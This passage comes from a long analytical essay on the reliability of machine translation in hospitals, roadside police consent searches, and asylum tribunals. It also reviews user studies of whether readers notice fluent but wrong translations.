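which is 1,000 tablets of 50 micrograms, or about 36 boxes of 28, every morning.

Nobody would manage that. A patient who sees "50" on both the box and the sheet will quite likely take one tablet, which is correct. The packaging offers less protection when a clinician abroad copies the dose from a translated letter into a new prescription, or when someone draws up a medicine from bulk stock. A smaller mistake may be more dangerous for a patient at home. If "half a tablet" became "one and a half tablets", the dose would triple and the instruction would still seem normal.

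Writing "micrograms" in full removes this risk. For the rest of the text, Khoong and colleagues advise checking the spelling, keeping the grammar simple, and avoiding jargon and colloquial phrases. In their Chinese sample, "if you pass out" became "if you pass". These edits take little effort and also help patients who do read English.

### When the alternative is no translation

How good a translation has to be depends on what the patient would get without it, which is often a sheet in English. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their discharge instructions in that language. Professional translation is slow and expensive, and *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) notes that some hospitals don't use it at all.

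Khoong told Kurtzman, who wrote up the 2019 study for the University of California, that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". In the study, Google produced about 40 accurate sentences for every potentially harmful one in Spanish, and about 10 in Chinese. For a patient who can't read the original sheet, machine translation is worth having if the accurate sentences do more good than the harmful ones do damage. That seems likely for Spanish. It was less clear for Chinese in 2019, because one harmful sentence such as "keep taking kidney medicine" could easily outweigh ten accurate ones about rest and follow-up.

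The Seattle results for Somali point the other way. With serious errors in 92% of sections, the English sheet is safer, partly because patients know they can't read it and may ring the hospital or ask a neighbour for help. Patients given a page in their own language have less reason to do either. The 2026 review makes a related observation about spoken interpretation, that imperfect AI often reassures patients while their clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. That reassurance is good for frightened patients, but it doesn't show that they received the right message.

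These studies all scored text, and none tracked what patients did with it. The "potential for harm" is therefore a judge's estimate, and the benefit of having readable instructions is also a guess. The review does cite a finding that any language assistance improves comprehension, adherence and satisfaction compared with improvised help.

An interpreter on the phone is usually a third option. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English sheet, having a qualified interpreter go through it aloud, and using teach-back to check that the patient has understood. But the patient then has to rely on memory at home, because they can't read the sheet. Khoong and colleagues would have the patient read the machine translation while listening to the spoken instructions, and would print the English and a warning beside it. A hospital could also have the patient read the translated sheet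 aloud to the interpreter, who would tell the clinician in English what it says. Khoong's translators did roughly the same test, and it would take a few minutes for a one-page sheet.

Hospitals could also have professionals translate template text, which many patients receive and which needs translating only once. In the Seattle sample, 27 of the 34 instructions consisted entirely of template text. Machine translation, with the human check that US rules require for critical medical text, would then be needed only for the parts written for individual patients.

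Two-year-old Awaab Ishak died in England in 2020 after long exposure to mould in his family's flat. Days earlier, he had been in hospital with only his mother, who spoke very little English, and staff used Google Translate for the discharge instructions instead of calling an interpreter. The Linguist, a magazine for language professionals, calls those instructions important but not precise enough. It also notes that nobody determined that machine translation caused the death. The coroner concluded that the family should have had an appropriate translator, and that without one they may have been less able to explain their worries or understand advice. Staff later found an Arabic-speaking family doctor to explain to the parents that nothing more could be done.

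Cases like this are why some researchers want a much stricter rule. In *AI translation is Replacing Interpreters in GP Care*, Cronin and Kelly argue that doctors should stop using AI tools that weren't designed and tested for medical interpreting, and should have trained interpreters available in person, by video or by phone. They are surely right when a doctor is discussing a diagnosis and can reach an interpreter by phone. But if the rule applied to every written note in every language, many patients would get only the English sheet. Carpuat and colleagues consider under-use of machine translation a problem as well as over-trust, and the evidence on Spanish discharge notes supports them.

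Hospitals are also seeking or testing translation technology. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year, about 26 times a day, and is looking for technology to help with patients who have little or no English, according to the Waterford News & Star's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026). In Australia, Monash Health has begun a trial, announced in June, of a live translation tool that it is developing with the company Heidi. The trial starts with 10 languages, in a network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, according to Lagonsin's *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (2026).

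The Irish Times columnist Newton Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, called AI translation in health care a good news story in December. He argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. An emergency department is a hard place to work, but the language mattered a great deal in every study here, and a tool that copes with Spanish there may still fail in Somali at a quiet clinic. Misunderstandings are also easier to clear up in speech than on paper, because a confused patient can ask again. Because language matters so much, Monash would learn more from a separate result for each of its ten languages than from an average.

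## Police searches and asylum claims that relied on machine translation

American police officers use translation apps at the roadside, as clinicians do in hospitals, because nobody present speaks both languages and an interpreter takes time to find. Without a warrant or other legal ground for a search, an officer needs the driver's permission, which the driver can't give if the app has turned the question into a different one. A driver who faces charges can ask a judge to keep the evidence out of the trial. These suppression hearings produce good records of how people respond to machine translations, because cameras film the stop, interpreters testify about the translation, and the officer has to explain why the app seemed good enough.

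### "Can I find the car?"

Around 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Judge Carlos Murguia of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas described the encounter in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, decided in June 2018.

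Wolting typed English questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered in Spanish or broken English. This worked for routine matters, and Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora came from El Paso, was going to see an uncle, and was driving his girlfriend's car. Wolting gave him a warning, said "Adios", then called him back for more questions. Cruz-Zamora mentioned that he had $7,700 in cash to buy a car. Wolting testified that he then typed either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?", and pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. According to Wolting, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go" and told Wolting not to steal his money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

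Google Translate turned "Can I search the car?" into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* This is grammatical Spanish, but it asks whether the trooper can look for the car, which both men could already see. *Buscar* means "search for", so its object is the thing that someone hopes to find. A Spanish speaker who wanted to look through a car would use *registrar* or *buscar en* ("search in"). Google Translate rendered the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car?", so backtranslation would have exposed this error in seconds.

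Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording of the stop, said that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in those words, and that Cruz-Zamora would have had to guess what the question meant. Sara Gardner counted nine times when he said he didn't understand. At one point he seemed to read back a question about his driving licence as "Do you have a driver for the license?" He could probably guess what that meant, but Gardner thought a tool that left people guessing was not reliable enough for interpreting.

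She also testified that Google Translate can't take context into account. That was too strong even then, since a neural system uses the whole sentence. But the sentence "Can I search the car?" doesn't indicate that a police officer is asking. A user could include that fact in a prompt to an LLM, which would probably then use a better verb.

The camera recorded the two men's voices but not the laptop screen, so there is no record of what Wolting typed or what Spanish appeared. Just before the apparent consent, Cruz-Zamora said in Spanish that something was "in front of the car because I'm going to look for it", and then *¿cómo?*, which can mean "how?" or "what do you mean?" Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora said "Ah, okay," then "yeah", "go" and "yes". The words "look for it" suggest that *buscar* was on the screen and that he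 had read it in its ordinary sense. The second translation may have been better.

The government had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Murguia ruled that the government had failed to do so, because nobody could show which question Cruz-Zamora had answered, and he might have taken the words for an order. The remark about the money suggests that Cruz-Zamora did expect a search inside the car, since a man who expects a stranger to look for his car has little reason to worry about theft from inside it. Murguia did not address the remark in explaining the ruling.

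Prosecutors also asked Murguia to admit the drugs because Wolting had acted in good faith. American courts sometimes allow this, usually when someone other than the officer made the mistake. The prosecutors argued that Google Translate had made the mistake, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether a human interpreter is accurate either. The argument has some merit, but an interpreter can ask the officer what he means, see that the driver is confused, and testify later about what was said. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas suppressed the evidence. Murguia held that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a name or a destination, but not to get consent for a search, especially when he had more reliable options. That last point was a little harsh, since Wolting had testified that he didn't know he could call a live translator.

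### When the errors were obvious

Wolting couldn't read the faulty Spanish translation, but Trooper Jeremy Hoy of Pennsylvania received faulty translations in English and carried on. In December 2018 he stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only a few words of English, and the two passed Hoy's phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate. The app treated any pause as the end of a sentence. According to Dubow (2021), in *Com. v. Carmenates*, the opinion of Pennsylvania's Superior Court, some of the driver's long answers produced no English at all, and others came out as short nonsense, such as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". A large toy bear lay over the luggage in the back, so he may have been explaining that it was a present. Hoy testified that he had no trouble understanding the answers.

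Hoy had Spanish consent forms in his car but didn't use one. About 12 minutes into the stop, he asked through the phone whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said *sí*, walked to his car and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed instead to a black duffel bag and gestured for him to open it. It contained marijuana, and the bags together held about 39 pounds.

Google may have translated this request perfectly. Trooper Hoy himself used the word "see", which is vague in English too. Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the bags, and that when Hoy started pointing, he didn't think he could refuse. Hoy still had Carmenates's licence and registration, and had kept him standing in the cold without a coat while Hoy sat in a heated car.

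The trial judge suppressed the marijuana. In September 2020, three appeal judges reversed that decision and found the consent valid, in an opinion by McLaughlin (2020) in *Com. v. Carmenates*. The court then withdrew that opinion, reheard the case before nine judges, and upheld the trial judge's decision in December 2021. Dubow gave particular weight to the unused form, the word "see" and the pointing.

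Fluency can't explain why Hoy trusted the app, because he didn't have a clear sentence to read, unlike the police who arrested the Palestinian builder in 2017. He also didn't need a warning that translations can be wrong, since he admitted in court that Google Translate is "not 100 percent accurate at times".

A second Pennsylvania case helps explain it. In February 2020, Corporal Mark Conrad stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza on the same interstate highway. When he asked where in New York she was going, Google Translate rendered her answer as "My boyfriend is a trailer; he doesn't live there." After some back and forth, Conrad worked out that the boyfriend drove a truck. The app also translated her plan to call the boyfriend as a plan to "mark" him, and turned a question about whether police had stopped her into one about whether she would "go by" the police. Several other answers were garbled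 too. Yet the two managed to communicate, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania's *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), and Conrad learned where she had come from, how long the trip had taken and whose car it was.

Getting by with the app probably misled both officers. When it failed, they could repeat the question or guess and carry on, so the errors seemed manageable. But most of the errors they could see were in translations from Spanish into English. The request to search was translated from English into Spanish, which only the driver could read. An officer can also spot a wrong answer about a truck when the next answer doesn't fit, but "yes" fits any request, and an officer who wants to search a car has little reason to question it.

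### Why other judges accepted the consent

Judges have accepted consent obtained through a translation app in several other cases. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) compares Cruz-Zamora's case with an earlier one from Texas. Federal appeal courts accepted such consent in *United States of America v. Adan Garcia-Garcia* (Gruender, 2020) and *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025). The judge in Ramirez-Mendoza's case reviewed several cases, including Mendez-Bernal, from Georgia.

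| Defendant and place | How the officer asked | What persuaded the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna, Texas (2017) | In English, then *¿Puedo buscar?* from Google Translate, with gestures | He had opened the trunk after the English request, and the officer relied on the app in good faith |
| Garcia-Garcia, Nebraska (appeal, 2020) | Through a phone app, then *¿permite?* ("may I?") while pointing at a suitcase | He answered earlier questions sensibly, led the officer towards the bags and didn't object |
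| Mendez-Bernal, Georgia (2020) | Through a phone app | A certified translation of the conversation indicated that he had agreed |
| Ceja-Torres, Kentucky (appeal, 2025) | In writing, through Google Translate | He nodded, showed no confusion and had no evidence of an actual mistranslation |

Context can make the meaning of a bad translation clear. Gruender describes an earlier case, Leiva, in which an officer using his own Spanish asked *¿Puedo buscar su coche?*, almost the same sentence as in the Kansas case. Defence experts said this meant "May I look for your car?" The judges accepted the consent anyway, because the car was right there and nobody could have thought the officer needed to look for it. The car was also there in the Kansas case, but Cruz-Zamora kept saying he didn't understand, including moments before the "yes".

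The surroundings were less helpful in Garcia-Garcia's case because he had two bags, a suitcase beside a bus and a small cloth bag on board. Kevin Finn, an investigator watching the bus station in Omaha, suspected the suitcase, which held heroin. Through the app, he asked to search Garcia-Garcia's *bolsa*, and Garcia-Garcia agreed. The Spanish word for a suitcase is *maleta*. A Spanish expert testified that *bolsa* usually means a small, soft bag, though it can cover a suitcase if the speaker points to one.

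The majority reasoned that Finn had first said *bolsa* while pointing to the ticket for Garcia-Garcia's only checked bag. Judge Kelly, dissenting, doubted that pointing at a ticket printed in English would change what the Spanish word meant to Garcia-Garcia. Outside, Garcia-Garcia headed for the passenger area of the bus until Finn stopped him. After the arrest, Finn told colleagues that the man had "another one up here" and went to look for it. When Finn used the same app to read him his rights, Garcia-Garcia said in broken English that he couldn't understand it, and Finn decided he needed an interpreter.

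Kelly seems to have the better account of what Garcia-Garcia understood when he first agreed, but the majority was deciding a different question. In the Eighth Circuit, which includes Nebraska, consent depends on whether the officer reasonably believed the person had agreed, not on what the person actually thought. This rule makes sense for ordinary misunderstandings, since officers can't know what someone is thinking. But it works badly for fluent mistranslations, because the harder an error is to notice, the more reasonable the officer's belief becomes.

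The Kentucky case has the same weakness. Ceja-Torres's lawyers produced screenshots in which Google Translate had turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register". Griffin replied that a driver asked for permission to "register" his vehicle would have looked confused, and this one had not. Looking for confusion is a fair test for an absurd mistranslation, but a driver who misreads a request as an order, or thinks the officer only wants to check the tyres, has no reason to look confused.

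The screenshots probably showed a correct translation that looked wrong when translated back into English. The word in them was presumably *registrar*, which means both "to register" and "to search", and is the normal word for a police search. The same verb appeared in Ramirez-Mendoza's case, where the prosecutors called no witness to say what it meant, though a single Spanish speaker could have settled the question. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania therefore refused to assume that *registrar* means "to search", although judges elsewhere had accepted *buscar*, which is a worse translation.

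A smaller change in that case was more serious. Conrad said, "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" According to an FBI linguist's transcript, the app's Spanish meant "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right". "Okay", which had made the sentence a request, became part of a statement about the car. The Spanish reads naturally, and Ramirez-Mendoza nodded. Judge Matthew Brann didn't rely on the transcript because the linguist hadn't testified, but noted that it would have hurt the government's case, since a statement is more coercive than a question.

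Brann found no valid consent. He called Google Translate a useful tool with "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", and wrote that it "need only fail once" for the consent to be worthless. He still admitted the evidence, because she had given Conrad a false identity, which, with other suspicious details, gave Conrad probable cause to search without permission. Conrad also had a drug-sniffing dog in his car the whole time.

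His point about failing once counters the argument, accepted by several courts, that an app that has worked so far can be trusted with the next question. Garcia-Garcia gave appropriate answers to five questions through the app, but a short run without errors is weak evidence of reliability, as it was with ChatGPT-4's twelve hospital translations. The earlier questions were also easier. "Where are you going?" has few possible meanings, and the answer shows whether the person understood it.

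The outcomes differ partly because appeal judges defer to the trial judge on questions of fact. The trial judges believed the officers in Nebraska and Kentucky and believed Carmenates in Pennsylvania, and all three findings stood on appeal. The cases are also a poor guide to how often apps mistranslate a search request, because drivers who were carrying nothing have no evidence to suppress and seldom go to court. A driver caught with 14 pounds of drugs also has a strong motive to say that he misunderstood.

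The simplest remedy for officers, which Hoy ignored, is an accurately translated consent form that the driver reads and signs. Brann described this as the apparent gold standard. Someone can check the form once, in advance, and it leaves a record of what the driver read. But a form can be mistranslated, just as an app can mistranslate speech. In 2002, a Tennessee court rejected a form with so many linguistic mistakes that it was nonsense.

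### A witness letter translated by ChatGPT

A judge who reads a translated letter has only the page, unless the writer comes to the hearing.

In October 2026, a judge of the UK's First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against refusals of asylum, noticed an odd sentence at the end of a witness's letter. It was an offer to reformat the text as an affidavit or make the wording more neutral, and it ended "let me know and I can adjust it". The witness, YR, had written that he knew the appellant from political activity in Egypt and that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's commentary on the case, quotes YR's exchange with the judge, CJ Williams. YR first said that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. When the judge asked about AI, YR said that he had written it himself in Arabic,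 ChatGPT had translated it, and his daughter had compared the two versions.

Nobody reported a mistranslation. Asking a bilingual reader to compare the texts is the right check, but a witness's daughter isn't independent, and the chatbot's offer still reached the tribunal. The offer mentions "more neutral wording", so ChatGPT may have done some drafting as well as translating. That could matter in this letter, because whether the appellant was a member or a *distinguished* member may affect how much danger he would face in Egypt.

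The Home Office's representative objected that YR's evidence went beyond what the appellant had said about his own role. A translation that strengthened a word or two could produce that kind of gap, though nobody suggested that this one had. The representative didn't argue that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had translated it, given that a person had also been involved.

Williams criticised the lawyers. The judge found it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter but the tribunal had to spot the sentence, and that someone due to give evidence in person had not made a witness statement with a statement of truth, a signed declaration that its contents are true. Lee advises anyone who files documents to check them for signs of AI use, including leftover chatbot text.

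The stricter duty comes from a case about invented citations, the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), in which judges wrote that lawyers must make sure their legal arguments are factually and legally accurate. It would be reasonable to apply the same standard to translated evidence, but searching for stray chatbot text would not meet it. A solicitor who reads no Arabic can delete a chatbot's offer from the end of a translated letter and still not know whether the rest is right.

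### Discrepancies in an asylum file

Asylum claimants often have few documents and no witnesses, so decisions depend heavily on whether their account is consistent. In another British appeal involving Egyptian court papers, one version gave a prison sentence of 25 years and another gave 15. The first judge said the appellant could have had the translation corrected, decided that the papers were forgeries and gave them no weight. In his appeal to the Upper Tribunal, the man said he had already submitted a correction, with a letter from his Egyptian lawyer and a new translation confirming 15 years. The case isn't known to involve machine translation, which can also change numbers.

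Other details are just as easy to damage. These examples are invented, but each starts from a real feature of the language or calendar.

| In the original | In one translation | In another | What an official might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian *u*, which means "he" or "she" | "He hid me" | "She hid me" | The claimant doesn't know who helped |
| Spanish *me detuvieron*, "they stopped me" or "they arrested me" | "They stopped me" | "They arrested me" | The claimant has exaggerated |
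| An Afghan date, 11/1400, which falls in January or February 2022 | "November 2021" | "February 2022" | The claimant has changed the date |
| The Dari name Gul, which also means "flower" | "Gul" | "Flower" | These are two different people |

Every translation in the table is fluent. Most of these changes would do little harm in a news article. But in an asylum case, an official may compare accounts of the same event across a written statement, an interview and a set of documents, perhaps translated by different people or programs. The Persian and Spanish originals are ambiguous on their own, so two careful translators might also translate them differently.

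Suppose an account contains 60 details that an official can compare, and a translation gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Suppose that, even with perfect translation, 5% of truthful accounts and 50% of false ones would contain a contradiction, because memory is imperfect and lying is difficult. These figures are made up, and the example treats every translation error as a visible contradiction.

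| | Perfect translation | 1 detail in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful accounts with a contradiction | 5% | 48% |
| False accounts with a contradiction | 50% | 73% |
| How much more common contradictions are in false accounts | 10 times | 1.5 times |

A contradiction is strong evidence of lying if the translation is perfect, but weak evidence if it isn't. An official who doesn't know how the translation was made will give the contradiction too much weight. Checking the original before relying on a contradiction would restore most of its value as evidence, and would take a bilingual reader a few minutes for each disputed detail.

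The burden of proof makes this worse for asylum claimants. American prosecutors who rely on consent to a search have to prove it, so doubt about the translation helped Cruz-Zamora and Carmenates. Asylum claimants have to make their own case, although the standard is lower than in a criminal trial, so doubt about the translation tends to count against them. They are also the people least able to resolve it. Many can't read the language their words were translated into, and may learn of a discrepancy only from the refusal letter. By then, saying the translation was wrong may sound like an excuse.

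The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports on two AI tools that the UK Home Office uses in asylum decisions, one of which summarises claimants' cases. Claimants have the same difficulty catching errors in a summary as in a translation. The campaign group found that the Home Office doesn't tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their cases, and that its subject experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

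## Experiments on whether readers notice wrong translations

Court cases and news stories cover only the mistranslations that someone eventually caught. To learn how many go unnoticed, researchers have to give people translations with known errors and see how they respond. Martindale and Carpuat's 2018 pilot study was an early attempt at this. The Stochastic Parrots paper cites it to support a claim about fluency, but the pilot's result is easy to overstate.

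### The 2018 pilot

Martindale and Carpuat recruited American adults through a survey company and showed each of them five short passages of translated news, presented as the work of one system. The first three and the last were the same good translations for everyone, and only the fourth varied between groups. A control group of 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that read well but had a different meaning from the original.

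For each passage, participants rated their trust in the translation and in the system and answered a question about the passage's meaning. They then read a human translation and rated their trust again. To ensure that the misleading version had misled the people who saw it, the analysis included them only if they chose the meaning the machine translation gave.

The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered with the next good translation. The misleading one cut it by only 0.21, which could easily have been chance. Martindale and Carpuat had expected people who believed a wrong translation and then learned the truth to lose more trust than people who saw an obviously bad one. Yet average trust in the misleading translation itself was 3.00 before people read the human version and 3.11 afterwards.

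Part of this result was almost inevitable, because readers can't judge adequacy from the output alone. More surprisingly, people still trusted the output once they had the human translation to compare. Martindale and Carpuat point out that they never checked whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may not have realised that they had been misled. They also note that they used only one example of each kind of error, that five passages are too few to follow how trust changes, and that participants had nothing at stake.

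Their figures support a more cautious conclusion. With only 28 people, the data would also fit a true drop in trust of about 0.8 after the misleading translation, two-thirds of the drop after the clumsy one. Before the experiment, 57% of the group that saw the misleading translation had a positive view of machine translation, against 31% of the group that saw the clumsy one. The clumsy translation also scored fairly low for adequacy, and half of the people who had answered every other question correctly got its meaning wrong, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question. Some of the lost trust may therefore reflect confusion about the meaning as well as dislike of the style.

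### Which wrong translations people believe

In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) estimated how often systems produce fluent but wrong output. They used 36 systems, half statistical and half neural, to translate TED talks from six languages into English. One program scored the fluency of each translated sentence, and another compared the sentence with the English of the original talk. Neural systems consistently produced more fluent but inadequate sentences than statistical ones, especially when their training data was scarce or unlike the talks. Even the worst system, a neural one for Chinese, produced them in under 2% of sentences. It turned a line about crows teaching their young into "I'm afraid I'm not going to have to go to bed."

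The 2% covers only extreme errors. The researchers set their threshold for low adequacy by pairing sentences at random, so a translation fell below it only if it was about as far from the original as an unrelated sentence. "Push the button" shares most of its words with "Do not push the button", so it would almost certainly have counted as an adequate translation.

In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) had 63 salaried translators read English translations of talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. Working from the English alone, the translators scored each sentence for fluency and believability (how likely its meaning was to match the original). Then they saw the source and scored adequacy.

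One speaker had lost his films in a fire, except for one called "Sputnik", whose negative was elsewhere. Four translations of his line about it show how a translation's believability can differ from its adequacy.

| | More adequate | Less adequate |
|---|---|---|
| **More believable** | "Sputnik" was in the city center, the negative. It was not affected. | "putnik" was an interactive film. |
| **Less believable** | sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched. | spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city |

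Believability had a correlation of 0.94 with fluency and 0.73 with adequacy, where 1 is a perfect match. The translators scored fluency and believability together from the same text, which may have raised the first figure. Still, about 7% of the fluent sentences were not believable, and 10% of the disfluent sentences were believable. One of the lines the translators doubted said that the speaker's son was a vending machine.

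Overall, 22% of the sentences were believable but inadequate, compared with the earlier figure of under 2%, even though both studies used the same neural systems on the same talks. The figures differ because the studies defined errors differently. The 2021 study counted a sentence as believable but inadequate if it scored above the translators' own average for believability and below their average for adequacy, so the label could include quite small faults. The rate of errors that would matter to a patient or a suspect probably lies somewhere between the two figures.

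### People chatting through a translator

People in a translated conversation can question each other, unlike readers of a translated news story, who can't question its author. In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) had 19 pairs of people chat in writing through Google Translate. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, and each saw only a translation of the other's messages. They played a landlord and tenant, a client and cleaner, or a parent and prospective nanny, who had to settle a disagreement and arrange a time to meet. Ten pairs succeeded. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants the transcript with the original messages.

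Participants judged the translations mostly by how fluent they were and whether they fitted the conversation. When a message confused them, they usually carried on. Robertson and Díaz counted 109 responses to confusing messages. In 60 of them the reader ignored the confusing part, in 21 the reader guessed, and in 20 the reader asked what the other person meant.

Participants often guessed the meaning correctly. One read "if you can pay for the training, you can take a class" and rightly took the second "you" to mean "I". But a reply that fits the conversation can look like proof of understanding even when the guess was wrong. In one chat, a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy, then asked whether the nanny had looked after children with allergies and had trained with an EpiPen, an emergency injector. The nanny, reading in Igbo, thought the parent was saying the child was stubborn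 and answered, "I can handle them." The parent took this as a yes and moved on. When the interview began, the nanny said he had understood everything.

Robertson and Díaz say that people rarely thought they had understood a message when they hadn't, but the researchers probably missed some cases. Their interviews with the people who wrote in English focused on messages those people had marked as confusing, which wouldn't have included a convincing mistranslation. Every pair also included someone who could read both languages, and such people can sometimes work out the original from a bad literal translation. Both points suggest that the problem is more common among people who need the software. On the other hand, a real parent would probably have asked more about the allergy.

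The chats also show why a wrong translation can damage someone's reputation. A tenant wrote, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?" The landlord read "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling" and was surprised by the tone. He had earlier blamed the software when it left words untranslated, but this sentence was good English, so he assumed the tenant had chosen the words.

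Trying to write more simply could also make a message ruder. One client shortened a request repeatedly, until "can you please clean the building" became an order to have it clean by the next day. Robertson and Díaz also cite a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which people blamed their partner less for errors when they believed a machine was translating than when they believed the partner was writing in a second language. As translations become more fluent, readers get fewer reminders that a machine is involved.

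### The museum study

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. She had left four messages about places in the museum. For each message, visitors saw the Spanish and an English translation, rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and chose which of two photos matched the message. They then rated their confidence and learned whether they had picked the right photo.

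The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained errors, and each visitor saw only one of three kinds.

| Kind of error | What the Spanish means | What visitors read | Does the English point to the wrong photo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy English | I looked at the children's books in the library room | I looked at the children's bros in the library room | No |
| Wrong meaning, no effect on the choice | There were several small screens | There were several girls in glasses | No, because the right photo shows screens with women in glasses on them |
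| Wrong meaning that affects the choice | There were several small screens | There were several girls in glasses | Yes, to an audience watching a girl in glasses |

The Spanish word *chicas* can mean "small" or "girls", which explains the mistake. The researchers paired the same mistranslation with two different photos, so they could change its consequences without changing the error itself.

Visitors fell into three groups by how much Spanish they said they knew. "Noticed" in the next table means a group rated the faulty translations clearly lower than the correct ones.

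| Visitors' Spanish | Number of visitors | Noticed clumsy English | Noticed wrong meaning | Chose less accurately when the error mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

Knowing some Spanish didn't protect people from the errors that mattered. This group included everyone between no Spanish and high proficiency, so the result gives little indication of how much Spanish a person needs to be protected. Visitors with no Spanish didn't even rate "children's bros" lower, although English speakers with no other help had spotted such errors when the researchers tested the material beforehand. The 63 people were split across three kinds of error, and about 21 in each group was too few to rule out a modest ability to notice errors.

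Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices. But in every group, visitors were about as confident after a faulty translation as after a correct one. Visitors who chose the wrong photo because of an error were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English. Comparing the two didn't help visitors unless they could read Spanish well.

Seeing the consequences of an error made people slightly warier of the software. On a five-point scale of willingness to use the translator again, visitors who saw harmless mistranslations averaged 3.00, and those misled by the errors averaged 2.90. The uncertainty reported around each average is larger than this gap, so the experiment needs repeating. Clumsy English, such as "children's bros", lowered the average to 2.81, so it put people off at least as much as an error that led them to the wrong answer, much as in the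 2018 pilot. One of the four harmless mistranslations was barely an error, since it only changed a baby girl to a baby.

### Two explanations of why people rely on bad translations

The Stochastic Parrots paper suggests that people rely on a bad translation because it reads well and they believe it. But in Xiao and colleagues' account, visitors who couldn't read Spanish well relied on the translations less out of confidence than because they did not "know what else to do".

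| | Readers believe fluent text | Readers have no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| After a fluent mistranslation | They feel sure of it | They may doubt it but use it anyway |
| After a clumsy translation | They become suspicious and rely on it less | They keep relying on it |
| With an interpreter a phone call away | They don't call, because nothing seems wrong | They call |
| Remedy | Give them a reason to doubt, such as a warning on suspect passages | Give them someone to ask or a way to check, and teach them how |

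The museum results fit reasonably well with the idea that people follow translations because they lack alternatives, since visitors who didn't know Spanish were less confident but still followed the English. However, the experiment's design partly produced this result, because visitors had to choose one of two photos and couldn't ask for help or decline to answer. Even someone who thought the translation was terrible had good reason to pick the photo that matched it, since they had no other evidence. The researchers also didn't ask visitors why they had followed the translation, but inferred their reasons from their ratings and a short question about strategy.

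Interviews with clinicians by Deng and colleagues provide better evidence for this explanation. A family doctor described using Google Translate for rarer languages "out of sheer desperation" at six in the morning, after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter. Fluent prose hadn't fooled this doctor. Other clinicians made sure to get an interpreter when they needed a patient's consent, and one kidney specialist said that nobody would back up a doctor who had relied on Google.

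Belief in fluent text better explains the 2017 arrest, since the police could probably have asked an Arabic reader first. Trooper Hoy's case in Pennsylvania is harder to explain, because he could see that the English was nonsense and had Spanish consent forms in his car. Neither explanation covers readers who don't want to check.

People may act on a wrong translation because they believe it, or because they doubt it but have nobody to ask. Both causes can operate together, and the right remedy depends on which is stronger. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people in a police station and 100 in an understaffed clinic at night receive the same wrong translation. In the police station, 80 believe it and the other 20 can all ask a bilingual colleague. In the clinic, only 20 believe it, but just one in ten of the doubters can reach an interpreter. A warning that makes half of the believers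 doubt would reduce the number who act on the translation from 80 to 40 in the police station, but only from 92 to 91 in the clinic.

| | Act on the error with no remedy | With a warning | With an interpreter for everyone who wants one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police station | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Clinic at night | 92 | 91 | 20 |

In the clinic, the 92 are the 20 people who believe the translation and 72 of the 80 who doubt it. The warning does almost nothing there, because it only leads more people to doubt the translation when they have nobody to ask. Likewise, an interpreter doesn't help an officer who sees no reason to call one. The results of experiments with warnings and checking aids, which the next section covers, therefore probably depend on what else the participants can do.

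### High stakes and longer texts

None of these participants stood to lose much. The museum visitors risked a wrong answer in a game, and the people in the chats were acting. The texts were also short, from single sentences in the museum to a few sentences in the pilot. Some studies published in 2026 come closer to cases where a wrong translation matters.

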